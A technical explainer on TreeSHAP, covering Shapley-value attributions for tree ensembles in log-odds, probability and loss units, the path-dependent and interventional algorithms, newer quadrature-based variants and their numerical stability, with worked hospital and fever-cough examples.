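# TreeSHAP and the rescale rule: explaining a tree ensemble's log-odds, probabilities and loss

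## Tree ensembles, Shapley values and the units of an explanation

TreeSHAP is a family of algorithms that divide a decision-tree model's prediction among its input features. Each feature's share is a Shapley value, a quantity from cooperative game theory. TreeSHAP works on the trees' raw output, which for a classifier is usually a score in log-odds, a unit that few people outside statistics use. A doctor or loan officer would rather have shares of a probability, and an engineer whose model has begun to fail wants shares of its error. The rescale rule is a shortcut that converts log-odds shares into shares of a probability or an error. It takes little computation, but its results are in general approximate.

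### Trees and their raw output

A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to a row of data. Each test compares one feature with a threshold, and the answer determines which of two branches the row follows. The row takes a single path from the root to a leaf, and the number stored in that leaf is the tree's prediction.

Practitioners seldom rely on one tree. A random forest averages the outputs of many trees. Gradient boosting builds trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones, and adds up their outputs. *qshap* (Jiang, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) writes the prediction after tree k as the prediction after tree k−1 plus a learning rate times the output of tree k. Both kinds of model are tree ensembles, which people use widely on tabular data. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) lists finance, medicine, ecology and law enforcement among the fields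 that explain such models with Shapley values.

Suppose a hospital model uses two small trees to estimate the risk that a patient will die within a year, given the patient's age and blood pressure.

- Tree 1 tests age only. It returns −1 for patients of 60 or younger and +1 for older ones.
- Tree 2 tests blood pressure first. At 140 or below it returns −1. Above 140 it tests age as well, and returns 0 for patients of 60 or younger and +2 for older ones.

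An older patient with high blood pressure scores 1 + 2 = 3, and a younger patient with normal pressure scores −1 − 1 = −2. These sums are the raw output, which is the trees' combined output before any transformation.

The unit of the raw output depends on the software. According to the documentation of the Python library SHAP, binary XGBoost and LightGBM classifiers output log-odds, while scikit-learn's random forest classifier outputs probabilities. A regression model's raw output is usually the predicted quantity itself, but a model of positive amounts may add up its terms on a logarithmic scale. *SHAP for additively modeled features in a boosted trees model* (2022) warns that some implementations of TreeSHAP then return their values on that scale too.

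Log-odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), where p is the predicted probability. A score of 0 means even odds, and a score of 3 means odds of about 20 to 1. The logistic function leads back from a log-odds score z to a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The older patient's score of 3 becomes a probability of 0.953, and the younger patient's −2 becomes 0.119. The curve is steep in the middle and nearly flat at the ends, so raising the log-odds from −2 to 0 adds 0.381 to the probability, while an equal step from 3 to 5 adds 0.041.

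Once the outcome is known, the same score also gives an error. The log loss is −ln(p) if the event happened and −ln(1−p) if it did not. In terms of the raw output z, these are ln(1 + e^(−z)) and ln(1 + e^z). If the older patient dies, the model was nearly right and the log loss is 0.049. If the patient survives, the log loss is 3.049, because it penalizes confident wrong predictions heavily. Regression models more often use the squared loss, (y − f)², where y is the true value and f the prediction. The logistic function and the two losses are all transformations, meaning functions g applied to the trees' raw output.

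### How Shapley values divide a score

A game, in the sense that matters here, is a function v that gives a number to every subset S of the features. The number v(S) stands for the model's output when only the features in S are known. Adding feature i to S changes the output by v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), which is the feature's marginal contribution to S. That contribution usually depends on which features came before, so no single order gives a fair answer. The Shapley value is the average over all orders:

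φᵢ(v) = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here d is the number of features, |S| is the size of S, and the sum runs over every subset S that leaves out feature i. The fraction with the factorials is the proportion of the d! orderings of the features in which exactly the members of S come before i.

For the older patient, an absent feature takes the younger patient's value, which is one choice among several. With neither feature known, the score is −2. With age alone it is 0, with blood pressure alone it is −1, and with both it is 3. Age adds 2 if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 3. Blood pressure adds 1 if it comes first and 3 if it comes second, so its value is 2. On their own the two features would add 2 and 1, but together they add 5. The surplus of 2 comes from the second tree, where age matters only when blood pressure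 is high, and the Shapley value gives each feature half of it.

The two values sum to 5, the distance from −2 to 3. The attributions always add up to the explained output minus the reference output, a property called efficiency, or local accuracy in some papers. A feature that never changes the output, whatever else is known, gets exactly zero, as eye colour would if the hospital recorded it but no tree tested it. Shapley values are also linear, meaning that the values of two games added together are the sums of the values in each, and multiplying a game by a constant multiplies its values by the same constant. Laberge and Pequignot (2022), in *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP*, compare this to a salary: an employee of two companies should earn the sum of what each job pays. Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that only one way of dividing the total has all these properties and also gives interchangeable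 features equal shares.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) derives the same formula from a different list of conditions, of which the main one is consistency. If a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before to every subset, the feature's share must not fall. Older methods for trees broke this condition. *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) demonstrates this with two trees that predict a score from fever and cough. The numbers here are illustrative. Tree A tests fever first and returns 80 if the patient has both symptoms and 0 otherwise. Tree B tests cough first and returns the same score plus 10 whenever there is a cough, so cough matters more in tree B.

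The older method follows the patient's path down the tree and credits each test with the change in the average prediction. With patients spread evenly over the four leaves, cough receives 40 in tree A and only 25 in tree B, because the method considers the features only in the order the tree tests them. Shapley values average over both orders, and cough's credit rises from 30 in tree A to 35 in tree B.

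### What it means for a feature to be absent

The calculation for the older patient took its missing values from a younger one, and every Shapley explanation needs some way to handle missing features. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2022) point out in *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values* that most models require a value for every feature, so they can't be run on a subset. Someone has to decide what the model's output would be without a feature before Shapley's theorem can determine each feature's share.

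The choice of reference point can change the attributions. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, explain the output at (1, 1) of a model that multiplies two features. Each feature receives ½ when the reference point is (0, 0). When it is (1, 0), the first feature receives 0 and the second receives 1, because only the second differs between the two points. Both answers are correct, since each explains the change from a different reference point.

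With many possible reference points, there is also a choice about how to handle correlated features. One approach averages the model's output over cases that resemble the explained row in the features already known. For a patient known to be over 60, the missing blood pressure would be typical of people over 60. The other approach, called interventional, draws the missing values from a reference population regardless of the known ones. Sarpong and Commey note that the two agree in general only if the features are independent.

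Chen and colleagues prefer the interventional approach for finding faults in a model. Under the conditional approach, a feature the model never uses can receive credit because it correlates with one the model does use. The rule that irrelevant features get zero credit still holds, but a feature then counts as irrelevant if it doesn't change the conditional average, whether or not the model uses it. The drawback of the interventional approach is that it can pair values that never occur together in real cases.

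TreeSHAP handles absent features in one of two ways. When a tree splits on an absent feature, path-dependent TreeSHAP weights each branch by the number of training cases that followed it. Interventional TreeSHAP fills in absent features with values from background rows, which are cases the user supplies for comparison. Wettenstein and colleagues say the path-dependent version is more widely used because it is fast, although it can give different explanations for two trees that compute the same function. By default, the SHAP library uses the interventional version if the user provides background data and the path-dependent version otherwise.

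### Why the unit changes the calculation

Linearity makes it practical to compute exact Shapley values for an ensemble. The raw output is a sum of trees, so each feature's Shapley value for the ensemble is the sum of its values for the individual trees. In the hospital example, tree 1 gives age 2 and blood pressure 0, tree 2 gives age 1 and blood pressure 2, and the totals are the 3 and 2 from before. The Shapley formula runs over all subsets of features, more than a million of them for 20 features, but a single path in a tree usually involves only a few features. Laberge and Pequignot prove that dropping features that make no difference to a game leaves the values of the others unchanged, so each part of the calculation stays small.

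A non-linear transformation breaks this additivity. The logistic function of a sum is not the sum of the logistic functions, and how much a tree adds to the probability depends on the score from the other trees. If each of the two small trees is converted to a probability and explained separately, tree 1 accounts for a rise of 0.462 and tree 2 for a rise of 0.612. These total 1.074, but the model's probability rises by only 0.833. Applying the logistic function to the finished attributions is worse, because 3 and 2 become 0.953 and 0.881, which sum to 1.834.

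With only two features, we can easily compute exact Shapley values for the transformed output by transforming the output for each subset before applying the Shapley formula.

| Unit | Neither known | Age known | Pressure known | Both known | Value for age | Value for pressure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log-odds | −2 | 0 | −1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Probability | 0.119 | 0.500 | 0.269 | 0.953 | 0.532 | 0.301 |
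| Log loss, patient dies | 2.127 | 0.693 | 1.313 | 0.049 | −1.349 | −0.729 |
| Log loss, patient survives | 0.127 | 0.693 | 0.313 | 3.049 | 1.651 | 1.271 |

Age accounts for 60% of the change in log-odds, about 64% of the change in probability, and 65% or 57% of the change in log loss, depending on the patient's outcome. The model, the patient and the comparison are the same in every row. Multiplying the first row's attributions by a constant does not give the attributions in any other row, because the same marginal contribution in log-odds changes the probability by different amounts depending on where it falls on the curve.

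Lundberg and nine colleagues found in *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) that no simple adjustment turns exact Shapley values for the raw output into exact values for a non-linear function of it. Multiplying the output by a constant multiplies every Shapley value by that constant, and adding a constant leaves the values unchanged. A non-linear function, however, requires either a fresh calculation over subsets or an approximation.

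Squared loss is a partial exception. Its only nonlinear term is the square of the prediction, which for a single tree expands into products of pairs of leaves. Jiang and colleagues use this to compute exact Shapley values for squared loss in polynomial time, with path-dependent absence. For a boosted ensemble, they take the trees in order and explain how much each one reduces the error left by the trees before it. They compute that error with all features present, which avoids pairing every tree with every other but means that, when some features are missing, their game is not quite the squared loss of the whole ensemble. The method does not carry over to the logistic function or the log loss, because neither reduces to a finite set of such products.

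### A short history

Researchers used Shapley values to explain individual predictions before the name SHAP existed. Sarpong and Commey trace the idea to Štrumbelj and Kononenko, who estimated the values by sampling. In 2017, Lundberg and Lee showed that six existing explanation methods shared one additive form, and that Shapley values were the only solution of that form with the properties they wanted. Their tree paper of the same year introduced the first fast algorithm, now known as path-dependent TreeSHAP, which cut the running time from exponential in the number of features to polynomial in the size of the trees. *Explainable AI for Trees* added the interventional version, called Independent Tree SHAP, and explanations of a model's loss. The journal version, *From Local Explanations to Global Understanding with Explainable AI for Trees*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January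 2020.

The rescale rule came from work on neural networks. DeepLIFT, one of the six methods, compares a network's output with its output on a reference input and passes the difference back through the layers. Lundberg and Lee combined it with Shapley values in Deep SHAP. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021) then extended the rule to chains that mix trees, networks and linear models in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, and the journal version followed in August 2022. According to a footnote in the 2021 preprint, this generalised rule made the earlier loss explanations for trees possible, so it was in use before it was fully described.

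Work on explaining the raw output has continued since. In 2022, several years after the software came into wide use, Laberge and Pequignot published what they describe as the first complete proof that interventional TreeSHAP is correct. In 2026, Wettenstein and colleagues merged a new path-dependent algorithm into XGBoost. It ran 1.06 to 10.59 times as fast as the old one on ordinary processors. The SHAP library still offers its probability and log-loss options only with the interventional version of TreeSHAP.

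## How TreeSHAP computes exact values for the raw output

Because Shapley values are linear, TreeSHAP can explain an ensemble one tree at a time and add up the results. For each tree, it combines the outputs v(S) for every subset S of known features, using Shapley's weights. The path-dependent version computes v(S) from the tree alone, without background data, using the number of training cases that passed through each node (the node's cover).

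### The slow recursion

The simplest way to find v(S) is to walk down the tree from the root. If a node tests a feature in S, the walk takes the branch that the explained row would take. Otherwise, it takes both branches and averages the results, weighting each branch by its share of the node's training cases. If 30 of a node's 100 training cases went left, the result is 0.3 times the left-hand value plus 0.7 times the right-hand value. At a leaf, the walk returns the stored number. Mitchell, Frank and Holmes (2020), in *GPUTreeShap*, note that C4.5, an older tree-learning program, handles missing values in the same way.

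The fever and cough trees are small enough to work through by hand. Tree A tests fever first and returns 80 for both symptoms and 0 otherwise. Tree B tests cough first and returns the same values, plus 10 if there is a cough. The training cases are again spread evenly over the four leaves, and the patient has both symptoms.

Suppose that only the cough is known. In tree A, the walk can't choose a branch at the fever test, so it takes both. The no-fever branch returns 0. The fever branch leads to the cough test, where the answer is known, and returns 80. The average is 40. The other subsets work in the same way:

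| | Neither known | Fever known | Cough known | Both known | Value for fever | Value for cough |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tree A | 20 | 40 | 40 | 80 | 30 | 30 |
| Tree B | 25 | 45 | 50 | 90 | 30 | 35 |

In tree A, each symptom adds 20 if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so its attribution is the average, 30. In tree B, fever still adds 20 or 40, but cough adds 25 or 45, so cough's attribution is 35. Tree B adds 10 points for a cough, which raises the average prediction from 20 to 25 and cough's attribution by the other 5.

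This approach works for two features but soon becomes impractical as the number of features grows. Let T be the number of trees, L the largest number of leaves in any tree and M the number of features. The running time for one row is O(TLM2^M), meaning it grows at most in proportion to that product. M2^M is about 21 million with 20 features and about 32 billion with 30. One of the medical datasets in *Explainable AI for Trees* has 333 features.

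### Keeping track of subset sizes

The fast algorithm goes down the tree once, handling all the subsets together. At each split, the subsets that contain the tested feature take the same branch as the row being explained. The remaining subsets are divided between the two branches in proportion to the training counts. The algorithm tracks the share of subsets that reaches each leaf and uses it to calculate how much the leaf's value contributes.

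The algorithm keeps a list of flows with a separate entry for each possible subset size, because a subset's weight in the Shapley formula depends on its size. With three features, the weight is 1/3 for adding a feature to the empty set, 1/6 for adding it to either of the other two alone, and 1/3 for adding it to both. A single running total would mix flows from subsets of different sizes, and no later step could weight them correctly.

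Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, build the method from two operations, EXTEND and UNWIND. Both use two fractions for each feature on the path:

- z is the share of training cases that take this branch, which applies when the feature is absent.
- o applies when the feature is known. It is 1 if the explained row takes this branch and 0 if it doesn't.

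EXTEND runs at every step down the tree and adds the newly tested feature to the list. Each subset can include the new feature, which increases its size by one and multiplies its flow by o, or exclude it, which keeps its size the same and multiplies its flow by z. EXTEND also rescales the entries so that they have the right Shapley weights for the number of features added so far.

UNWIND reverses an EXTEND. The order of the features on the list doesn't matter, so UNWIND can remove any of them, not just the last one added. The algorithm does this when a path tests the same feature twice, such as age over 40 and then age over 60. It removes the earlier entry, multiplies the old fractions by the new ones and extends the list again, so age appears only once.

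The main use of UNWIND is at the leaves, where the algorithm removes each feature on the path in turn. The remaining entries add up to W, the weighted flow from all subsets of the other features. The algorithm then adds this amount to the removed feature's attribution:

W × (o − z) × c

Here c is the number stored in the leaf. For any subset, the leaf contributes c multiplied by o for each known feature on the path and by z for each absent one. When a feature becomes known, only its factor changes, from z to o, which is why the difference o − z appears.

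In tree A, only one leaf has a nonzero value. On the path to that leaf, both symptoms have z = ½ and o = 1. After EXTEND adds fever, the list holds ¼ for size zero and ½ for size one. After it adds cough, the list holds 1/12, 1/6 and 1/3. At the leaf, UNWIND removes fever, which leaves ¼ for cough unknown and ½ for cough known. These sum to W = ¾, so fever receives ¾ × ½ × 80 = 30. The calculation for cough is identical.

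Tree B has two such leaves. The leaf with value 90 contributes ¾ × ½ × 90 = 33.75 to each symptom. The leaf with value 10 is for patients who have a cough but no fever. This patient never reaches it, but it still affects the result because learning that the patient has a fever rules it out. For fever, o is 0 on this path, and the leaf contributes ¾ × (0 − ½) × 10 = −3.75. For cough, it contributes ¼ × ½ × 10 = 1.25. The totals are 30 for fever and 35 for cough, as in the table.

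The EXTEND listing printed in *Explainable AI for Trees* divides by the length of the list before the new feature is added, instead of the length afterwards. This gives wrong answers even for a tree with a single split, so the listing from Mitchell and colleagues is the better one to implement. The error seems to be confined to the printed version, since the developers compared their released code with the slow recursion on thousands of random models and datasets with fewer than 15 features.

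If D is the greatest depth of any tree, a path has at most D distinct features. Removing one takes at most about D steps, so the work at each leaf grows with D². The total time is O(TLD²), and the memory is O(D² + M). The number of features no longer affects the running time directly. For a model with 20 features and trees of depth 6, the factor that multiplies the number of leaves falls from about 21 million to 36.

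### Why one order is not enough

The older method for trees is an unpublished heuristic by a developer named Saabas. From tree A to tree B, it lowers cough's credit from 40 to 25 and raises fever's from 20 to 40, although only cough has become more important.

The order of the tests causes this. Tree-building programs put the most informative test first, so the extra 10 points move cough to the top of tree B. When features matter mainly in combination, as they do here, most of the change in the average happens at the last test on the path, and the Saabas method credits that change entirely to the feature tested there.

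The bias grows with depth. Suppose a tree returns 80 if a patient has fever, cough and headache, and 0 otherwise, and the training cases are spread evenly across the combinations of symptoms. For a patient with all three, the average prediction rises from 10 at the root to 20, 40 and 80, so the method credits the symptoms with 10, 20 and 40 in the order the tree splits on them. All three symptoms have the same effect in the model, so their Shapley values are equal, at 23.3 each. *Explainable AI for Trees* calls this bias particularly troubling because the features near the root are probably the most important ones.

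The Saabas attributions still add up to the correct total, so checking the sum won't reveal the bias. Some of the bias averages out across many trees that test features in different orders. Lundberg and nine colleagues proved that, for yes-or-no features, the Saabas values approach the Shapley values as the number of fully grown random trees goes to infinity. Boosted trees are neither random nor fully grown, so the proof offers limited reassurance about them.

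Common measures of a feature's importance across a whole dataset can have the same fault. Gain, for example, adds up the reduction in training error at every split on a feature, so it also depends on the order of the tree's splits. Lundberg and colleagues applied four such measures to tree B. Gain and a simple count of splits failed to rank cough above fever. The average size of the Shapley values ranked the two correctly, as did permutation importance, which measures how much the error rises when a feature's values are shuffled.

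### Speed and agreement with intuition

Sampling methods can estimate Shapley values for any model by running it on many combinations of features. *Explainable AI for Trees* compares TreeSHAP with two of them, IME and Kernel SHAP. In the simulated part of the comparison, the team ran each method ten times on XGBoost ensembles of 1,000 trees to see how much its answers varied. To keep that variation constant, the sampling methods needed model runs in proportion to the number of features. TreeSHAP ran thousands of times faster and gave the same answer every time.

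A second test used a model of chronic kidney disease, with 333 features and 10,745 patient visits. The team increased the number of samples until the standard deviation between repeated runs fell below 1% of the tenth-largest feature's effect. At that precision, explaining the dataset by sampling would take 1.8 days of processor time. Interaction values, which give a share to every pair of features, would take 3.3 years. These estimates understate the time sampling needs, because they count only the time spent running the model and use a single reference point for absent features. However, the 1% target is strict and the 3.3-year figure applies only to interactions, so sampling is slow but possible for ordinary attributions on a dataset of this size.

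Lundberg and colleagues report that TreeSHAP took 0.08 seconds to explain an XGBoost model with 100 features and 1,000 trees of depth 10.

*Explainable AI for Trees* also describes a test of whether Shapley values match the way people assign credit. The researchers recruited 33 English speakers in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each participant saw four small trees that computed a "sickness score" from fever and cough. A third symptom, headache, was present in every case but had no effect on the score. One tree added the points for fever and cough, while the others gave or withheld extra points depending on the combination. For each tree, participants divided each of three patients' scores among the symptoms, for 12 cases in all. The researchers took the most popular answer to each case as the consensus.

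The Shapley methods agreed with the consensus in all 12 cases, and the Saabas method failed in several cases with combined effects. In the tree that gave 2 points for each symptom and 6 more for having both, a patient with both scored 10. With a healthy person as the baseline, each symptom's Shapley value is 5, while the Saabas method would give 2 to whichever symptom the tree tested first and 8 to the other.

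This is stronger evidence against the Saabas method than for Shapley values. Fever and cough were interchangeable in all four trees, so anyone who divided the score equally between whichever of the two was present would have matched the Shapley values every time. An earlier study by Lundberg and colleagues has the same limitation. They showed tree A to 34 people and asked them to divide the rise in risk from 20 to 80. Equal shares were the most common answer. Some participants gave more to fever, and fewer still gave more to cough, as the Saabas method does. Neither study included tree B, which would have been a harder test because its Shapley values are unequal.

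### Faster and more stable algorithms

TreeSHAP can be slow and lose precision on deep trees. Its running time grows with the square of the depth, and UNWIND subtracts repeatedly. Subtracting two nearly equal numbers can make small rounding errors large relative to the result. Later researchers have looked for better ways to compute the same path-dependent values.

Mitchell and colleagues kept the original arithmetic but rearranged it for graphics processors. Each path from root to leaf contributes separately to the attributions, so a graphics processor can work on thousands of paths at once. One graphics card was up to 19 times as fast as two 20-core CPUs.

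Linear TreeSHAP (2022) gives each leaf a polynomial, the product of a factor (z + o·y) for every feature on the path. When the product is expanded, the coefficient of y² combines the terms for all subsets of size two, the coefficient of y³ those for subsets of size three, and so on, so the polynomial holds the same information as TreeSHAP's list. Because polynomials can be added, the algorithm combines all the leaves below a branch and applies the Shapley weights once to the sum, which reduces the factor D² in the running time to D.

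Linear TreeSHAP can lose numerical accuracy because it stores each polynomial as a set of values at chosen points, and recovering the coefficients means inverting a matrix that magnifies rounding errors. Li, Yu and Low (2026), in *TreeGrad-Ranker*, found that the matrix's condition number, which measures how much it can magnify these errors, exceeds 100,000 at depth 20 and grows exponentially beyond that. In their tests, the error of Linear TreeSHAP was up to 10^15 times that of their own algorithm, TreeGrad-Shap.

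TreeGrad-Shap and the other new algorithms of 2026 avoid the coefficients altogether. Imagine that every feature arrives at a random moment between time 0 and time 1. All orders of arrival are then equally likely, as the Shapley value requires. If a feature arrives at time t, each of the others has already arrived with probability t, so its factor in the leaf's product is on average (1 − t)z + t·o. The quantity W, which TreeSHAP finds with UNWIND, is the average of the product over all arrival times:

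W = ∫₀¹ Π [ (1 − t)zⱼ + t·oⱼ ] dt

The product runs over every feature j on the path except the feature that W is for. For fever in tree A, only cough is left, and its factor is ½ + ½t. The average of this factor over t from 0 to 1 is ¾, the same answer as before.

The algorithms compute the integral by Gauss–Legendre quadrature, which evaluates a function at a few chosen points and takes a weighted sum. With n points, the result is exact for any polynomial of degree up to 2n − 1. A path with k distinct features gives a polynomial of degree at most k − 1, so k/2 points, rounded up, are enough. For fever in tree A, the midpoint alone is enough, and the factor ½ + ½t is ¾ there. The method is also stable, because it adds and multiplies positive numbers and never subtracts nearly equal ones.

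TreeGrad-Shap uses as many quadrature points as it needs for an exact result. Quadrature-TreeSHAP, by Wettenstein and colleagues, always uses eight, so its running time barely depends on tree depth. Eight points guarantee an exact result only for paths with up to 16 distinct features. In practice, they were enough for trees with up to 48 distinct features on one path, since using more points made no visible difference at the output's 32-bit precision. On the same data, TreeSHAP became unstable once the trees were more than 32 levels deep.

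Across 12 XGBoost models, the new method was a median of 3.84 times as fast as TreeSHAP on a CPU. The gain was largest for models that took long to explain. For an ensemble of 10,000 trees trained on images of clothing, the time to explain 1,000 rows fell from 51.8 to 5.6 seconds. For a small housing model, both methods took about 0.003 seconds. On a GPU, the new method was 1.84 to 6.95 times as fast as the earlier program by Mitchell and colleagues.

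In *QuadraSHAP*, Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues (2026) apply the same integral to any model that is a sum of products of one-feature terms, which includes trees and some survival models. For trees, they choose the number of points from the length of the longest path. They tested their program on random forests trained to classify texts, most of them up to 100 levels deep. The table gives the time per explained row for two of the five forests, along with the largest gap between the sum of the attributions and the total it should equal.

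| Method | Film reviews (imdb), depth 20 | Review sentences (sst2), depth 100 | Largest gap in the forests of depth 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TreeSHAP | 27.4 ms | 1,707 ms | about 10^9 |
| Linear TreeSHAP | 6.8 ms | 87.4 ms | 10^186 to 10^271 |
| QuadraSHAP | 3.8 ms | 60.5 ms | at most 10^−13 |

A classifier's output normally lies between 0 and 1, so attributions that miss their total by a billion are useless. The imdb forest, which was only 20 levels deep, did not have this problem. Most users of boosted trees are therefore safe, since Mitchell and colleagues report that high-performance boosted ensembles almost never go deeper than 16 levels. Random forests are more exposed because people often let their trees grow much deeper. An easy way to catch a numerical breakdown like the one in the table is to compare the sum of the attributions with the prediction minus the average. This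 check would not catch a method that divides the right total in the wrong way.

Mohammadi and colleagues also compared their program with XGBoost 3.4.1's implementation of Quadrature-TreeSHAP on a graphics card. Theirs was faster in 17 of 18 tests, by a factor of 5.46 on average. They attribute the difference to programming, not mathematics, because both evaluate essentially the same integral. Their program keeps the trees in the card's memory between calls, while XGBoost prepares and transfers them again each time. The two programs' attributions differed by less than two millionths.

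### When equivalent trees get different values

All these algorithms compute exact Shapley values, apart from rounding, but only for the game that the training counts define. Because the game depends on those counts, two trees that compute the same function can receive different attributions. Wettenstein and colleagues credit this objection to two earlier papers.

A made-up example shows how this happens. Tree A's rule is still 80 for a patient with both symptoms and 0 otherwise, but fever and cough now usually occur together. Of 100 training patients, 40 have both, 40 have neither, 10 have only a fever and 10 have only a cough. Two trees trained on these patients compute the same function, but one tests fever first and the other tests cough first. Each tree's average output over these patients is 32.

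If only the fever is known in the tree that tests fever first, the walk reaches the cough test on the fever side, where 40 of the 50 training patients had a cough, and returns 0.8 × 80 = 64. If only the cough is known, the walk averages over the two branches at the root, where 50 of the 100 patients had a fever, and returns 0.5 × 80 = 40. It uses 50% because the root counts include all patients, although 80% of those with a cough had a fever. The recursion therefore reflects the correlation between the symptoms only when the fever is the known one.

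| | Neither known | Fever known | Cough known | Both known | Value for fever | Value for cough |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fever tested first | 32 | 64 | 40 | 80 | 36 | 12 |
| Cough tested first | 32 | 40 | 64 | 80 | 12 | 36 |

The order of the tests determines which symptom appears three times as important as the other, even though both have the same role in the model and in the data. This differs from the bias in the Saabas method, because TreeSHAP averages over both orders of adding the features. However, the values it averages depend on the shape of the tree. The problem disappears when the features are independent and the training counts reflect that, as in the original fever and cough example.

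An ensemble that gave the two trees equal weight would assign each symptom 24. Real ensembles also mix trees that test features in different orders, which probably reduces the effect, but boosting doesn't ensure an even balance. A true conditional average, based on how often the symptoms occur together, would give each symptom 24 for either tree. Interventional TreeSHAP with the same 100 patients as background data would give the same result, because its values depend only on the model's outputs, not on how the tree computes them.

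## Comparing the explained row with one background row at a time

Interventional TreeSHAP uses background rows instead of training counts. For a subset S of the features, it builds a hybrid row, with the explained row's values for the features in S and one background row's values for the rest, and takes the model's output for it. With x for the explained row, b for the background row and f for the model, the game is:

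v(S; b) = f(values from x for features in S, values from b for the others)

If S is empty, the hybrid row is b, and if S contains every feature, it is x. The Shapley values therefore add up to f(x) − f(b). The hospital example compared an older patient with a younger one in this way and gave 3 to age and 2 to blood pressure. Laberge and Pequignot describe these values as answers to contrastive questions, such as why a model predicts a higher risk of stroke for one person than for another.

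### Averaging over the background rows

Most users want to compare a patient with a population, not with one other person. For R background rows, the interventional game averages the outputs of the R hybrid rows:

v(S) = (1/R) Σ_b v(S; b)

The Shapley values of this game are the averages of the values for the single background rows. To prove it, let w(S) be the weight of the subset S in the Shapley formula. Then feature i receives:

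φᵢ = Σ_S w(S) × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

= Σ_S w(S) × (1/R) Σ_b [ v(S ∪ {i}; b) − v(S; b) ]

= (1/R) Σ_b Σ_S w(S) × [ v(S ∪ {i}; b) − v(S; b) ]

The second line writes out v as an average. The third changes the order of the two sums, which is possible because w(S) is the same for every background row. The inner sum is now the Shapley value for a single background row, which completes the proof. The proof doesn't depend on trees, so the result holds for any model.

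For example, tree A returns 80 for a patient with both fever and cough and 0 otherwise. The explained patient has both symptoms, and the background is the set of 100 patients in whom the symptoms usually occur together.

| Background patients | Number | Value for fever | Value for cough |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both symptoms | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither symptom | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Fever only | 10 | 0 | 80 |
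| Cough only | 10 | 80 | 0 |
| Average over all 100 | | 24 | 24 |

The two averages sum to 48, which is the patient's 80 minus the background's average of 32.

The averaging has to come after the comparisons. Suppose the hospital compares its older patient, who scores 3, with two others. One is 40 with a blood pressure of 120 and scores −2, and the other is 90 with a pressure of 170 and also scores 3. In the first comparison age receives 3 and blood pressure 2, and in the second both receive zero, so the averages are 1.5 for age and 1 for blood pressure. Averaging the two background patients first produces a patient of 65 with a pressure of 145, who also scores 3, so both features would receive zero. Chen and colleagues make the same objection to explaining a neural network by comparison with one average row.

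### Following two rows down a tree

With M features, running the model on every hybrid row would take 2^M runs for each background row. TreeSHAP sends x and b down the tree together instead, and applies these rules at each split:

- If both rows take the same branch, every hybrid row takes it too. The algorithm follows that branch and ignores the other.
- If the rows part on a new feature, the algorithm explores both branches. On x's branch it records that the feature comes from x, and on b's branch that it comes from b.
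- If the rows part on a feature already on record, the algorithm follows only the row that supplies it.

The last rule matters when a tree tests the same feature twice. Suppose x is 70 years old, b is 30, and the tree tests for age over 40 and then for age over 60. On x's side of the first test, the age comes from x, so the algorithm follows the over-60 branch. It skips the branch for ages 41 to 60 because every hybrid of these two rows has an age of either 30 or 70.

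Suppose that the rows have parted on V different features on the way to a leaf, and that the algorithm took x's branch for U of them. A hybrid row reaches this leaf only if it takes those U features from x and the other V − U from b. If the leaf holds the number c, the features receive:

- c × (U − 1)! (V − U)! / V! for each of the U features from x
- −c × U! (V − U − 1)! / V! for each of the V − U features from b

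All other features receive nothing from this leaf.

The weights can be derived by turning b into x one feature at a time, in random order. The row reaches the leaf if the first U of the V features to change are exactly the U that have to come from x, which happens with probability U!(V − U)!/V!. The last of those U features to change brings the row into the leaf and is credited with c. Each of the U is equally likely to be last, so dividing the probability by U gives the positive weight. The next of the V features to change takes the row out of the leaf and is credited with −c. Dividing the same probability by V − U gives the negative weight.

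This also shows why the values sum to f(x) − f(b). A row adds c when it enters a leaf and subtracts c when it leaves, so any leaf it passes through contributes nothing to the total. The row starts in b's leaf, which it only leaves, and ends in x's leaf, which it only enters, so the total is f(x) − f(b).

If the background patient has neither symptom, the two rows take different branches at both tests in tree A. Only the leaf for both symptoms has a nonzero value, and U = V = 2 at that leaf. The positive weight is 1! × 0!/2! = ½, so fever and cough each receive 40, as in the table.

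Tree B, which adds 10 points for a cough, also uses the negative weight. Its leaf for both symptoms holds 90 and gives each symptom 45. The leaf for a cough without fever holds 10, with U = 1 and V = 2, so it adds 5 to cough and subtracts 5 from fever. The totals are 50 for cough and 40 for fever.

The listing by Laberge and Pequignot, who prove these weights correct, is the better starting point for an implementation. The listing in *Explainable AI for Trees* appears to contain two errors. It defines a weight function with arguments U and V but calls it with them in the opposite order, which requires the factorial of a negative number. It also returns nothing at any leaf with U = 0. This skips b's own leaf, so the attributions add up to f(x) instead of f(x) − f(b). In the hospital example, age would receive 2 and blood pressure 1 instead of the correct 3 and 2.

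The second slip is easy to miss. Testing Tree A with a symptom-free background patient would not reveal it, because that patient's leaf holds 0. The released software seems to be free of it. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (Nadel and Wettenstein, 2025) gives a second proof of the weights and compares the paper's program with the SHAP library on 1,000 rows. No attribution differed by more than 0.00001.

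### Cost, and how to use a large background

The fast version does a constant amount of work at each node. At a leaf, it computes the positive and negative contributions once, without looping over the features, and passes both up the tree. When the explained row x and the background row b take different branches at a feature that hasn't already separated them on the path, that feature receives the positive total from x's branch and the negative total from b's branch. For one pair of rows and one tree, the running time is proportional to the number of leaves, L. With T trees and R background rows, explaining one row takes O(TRL) time.

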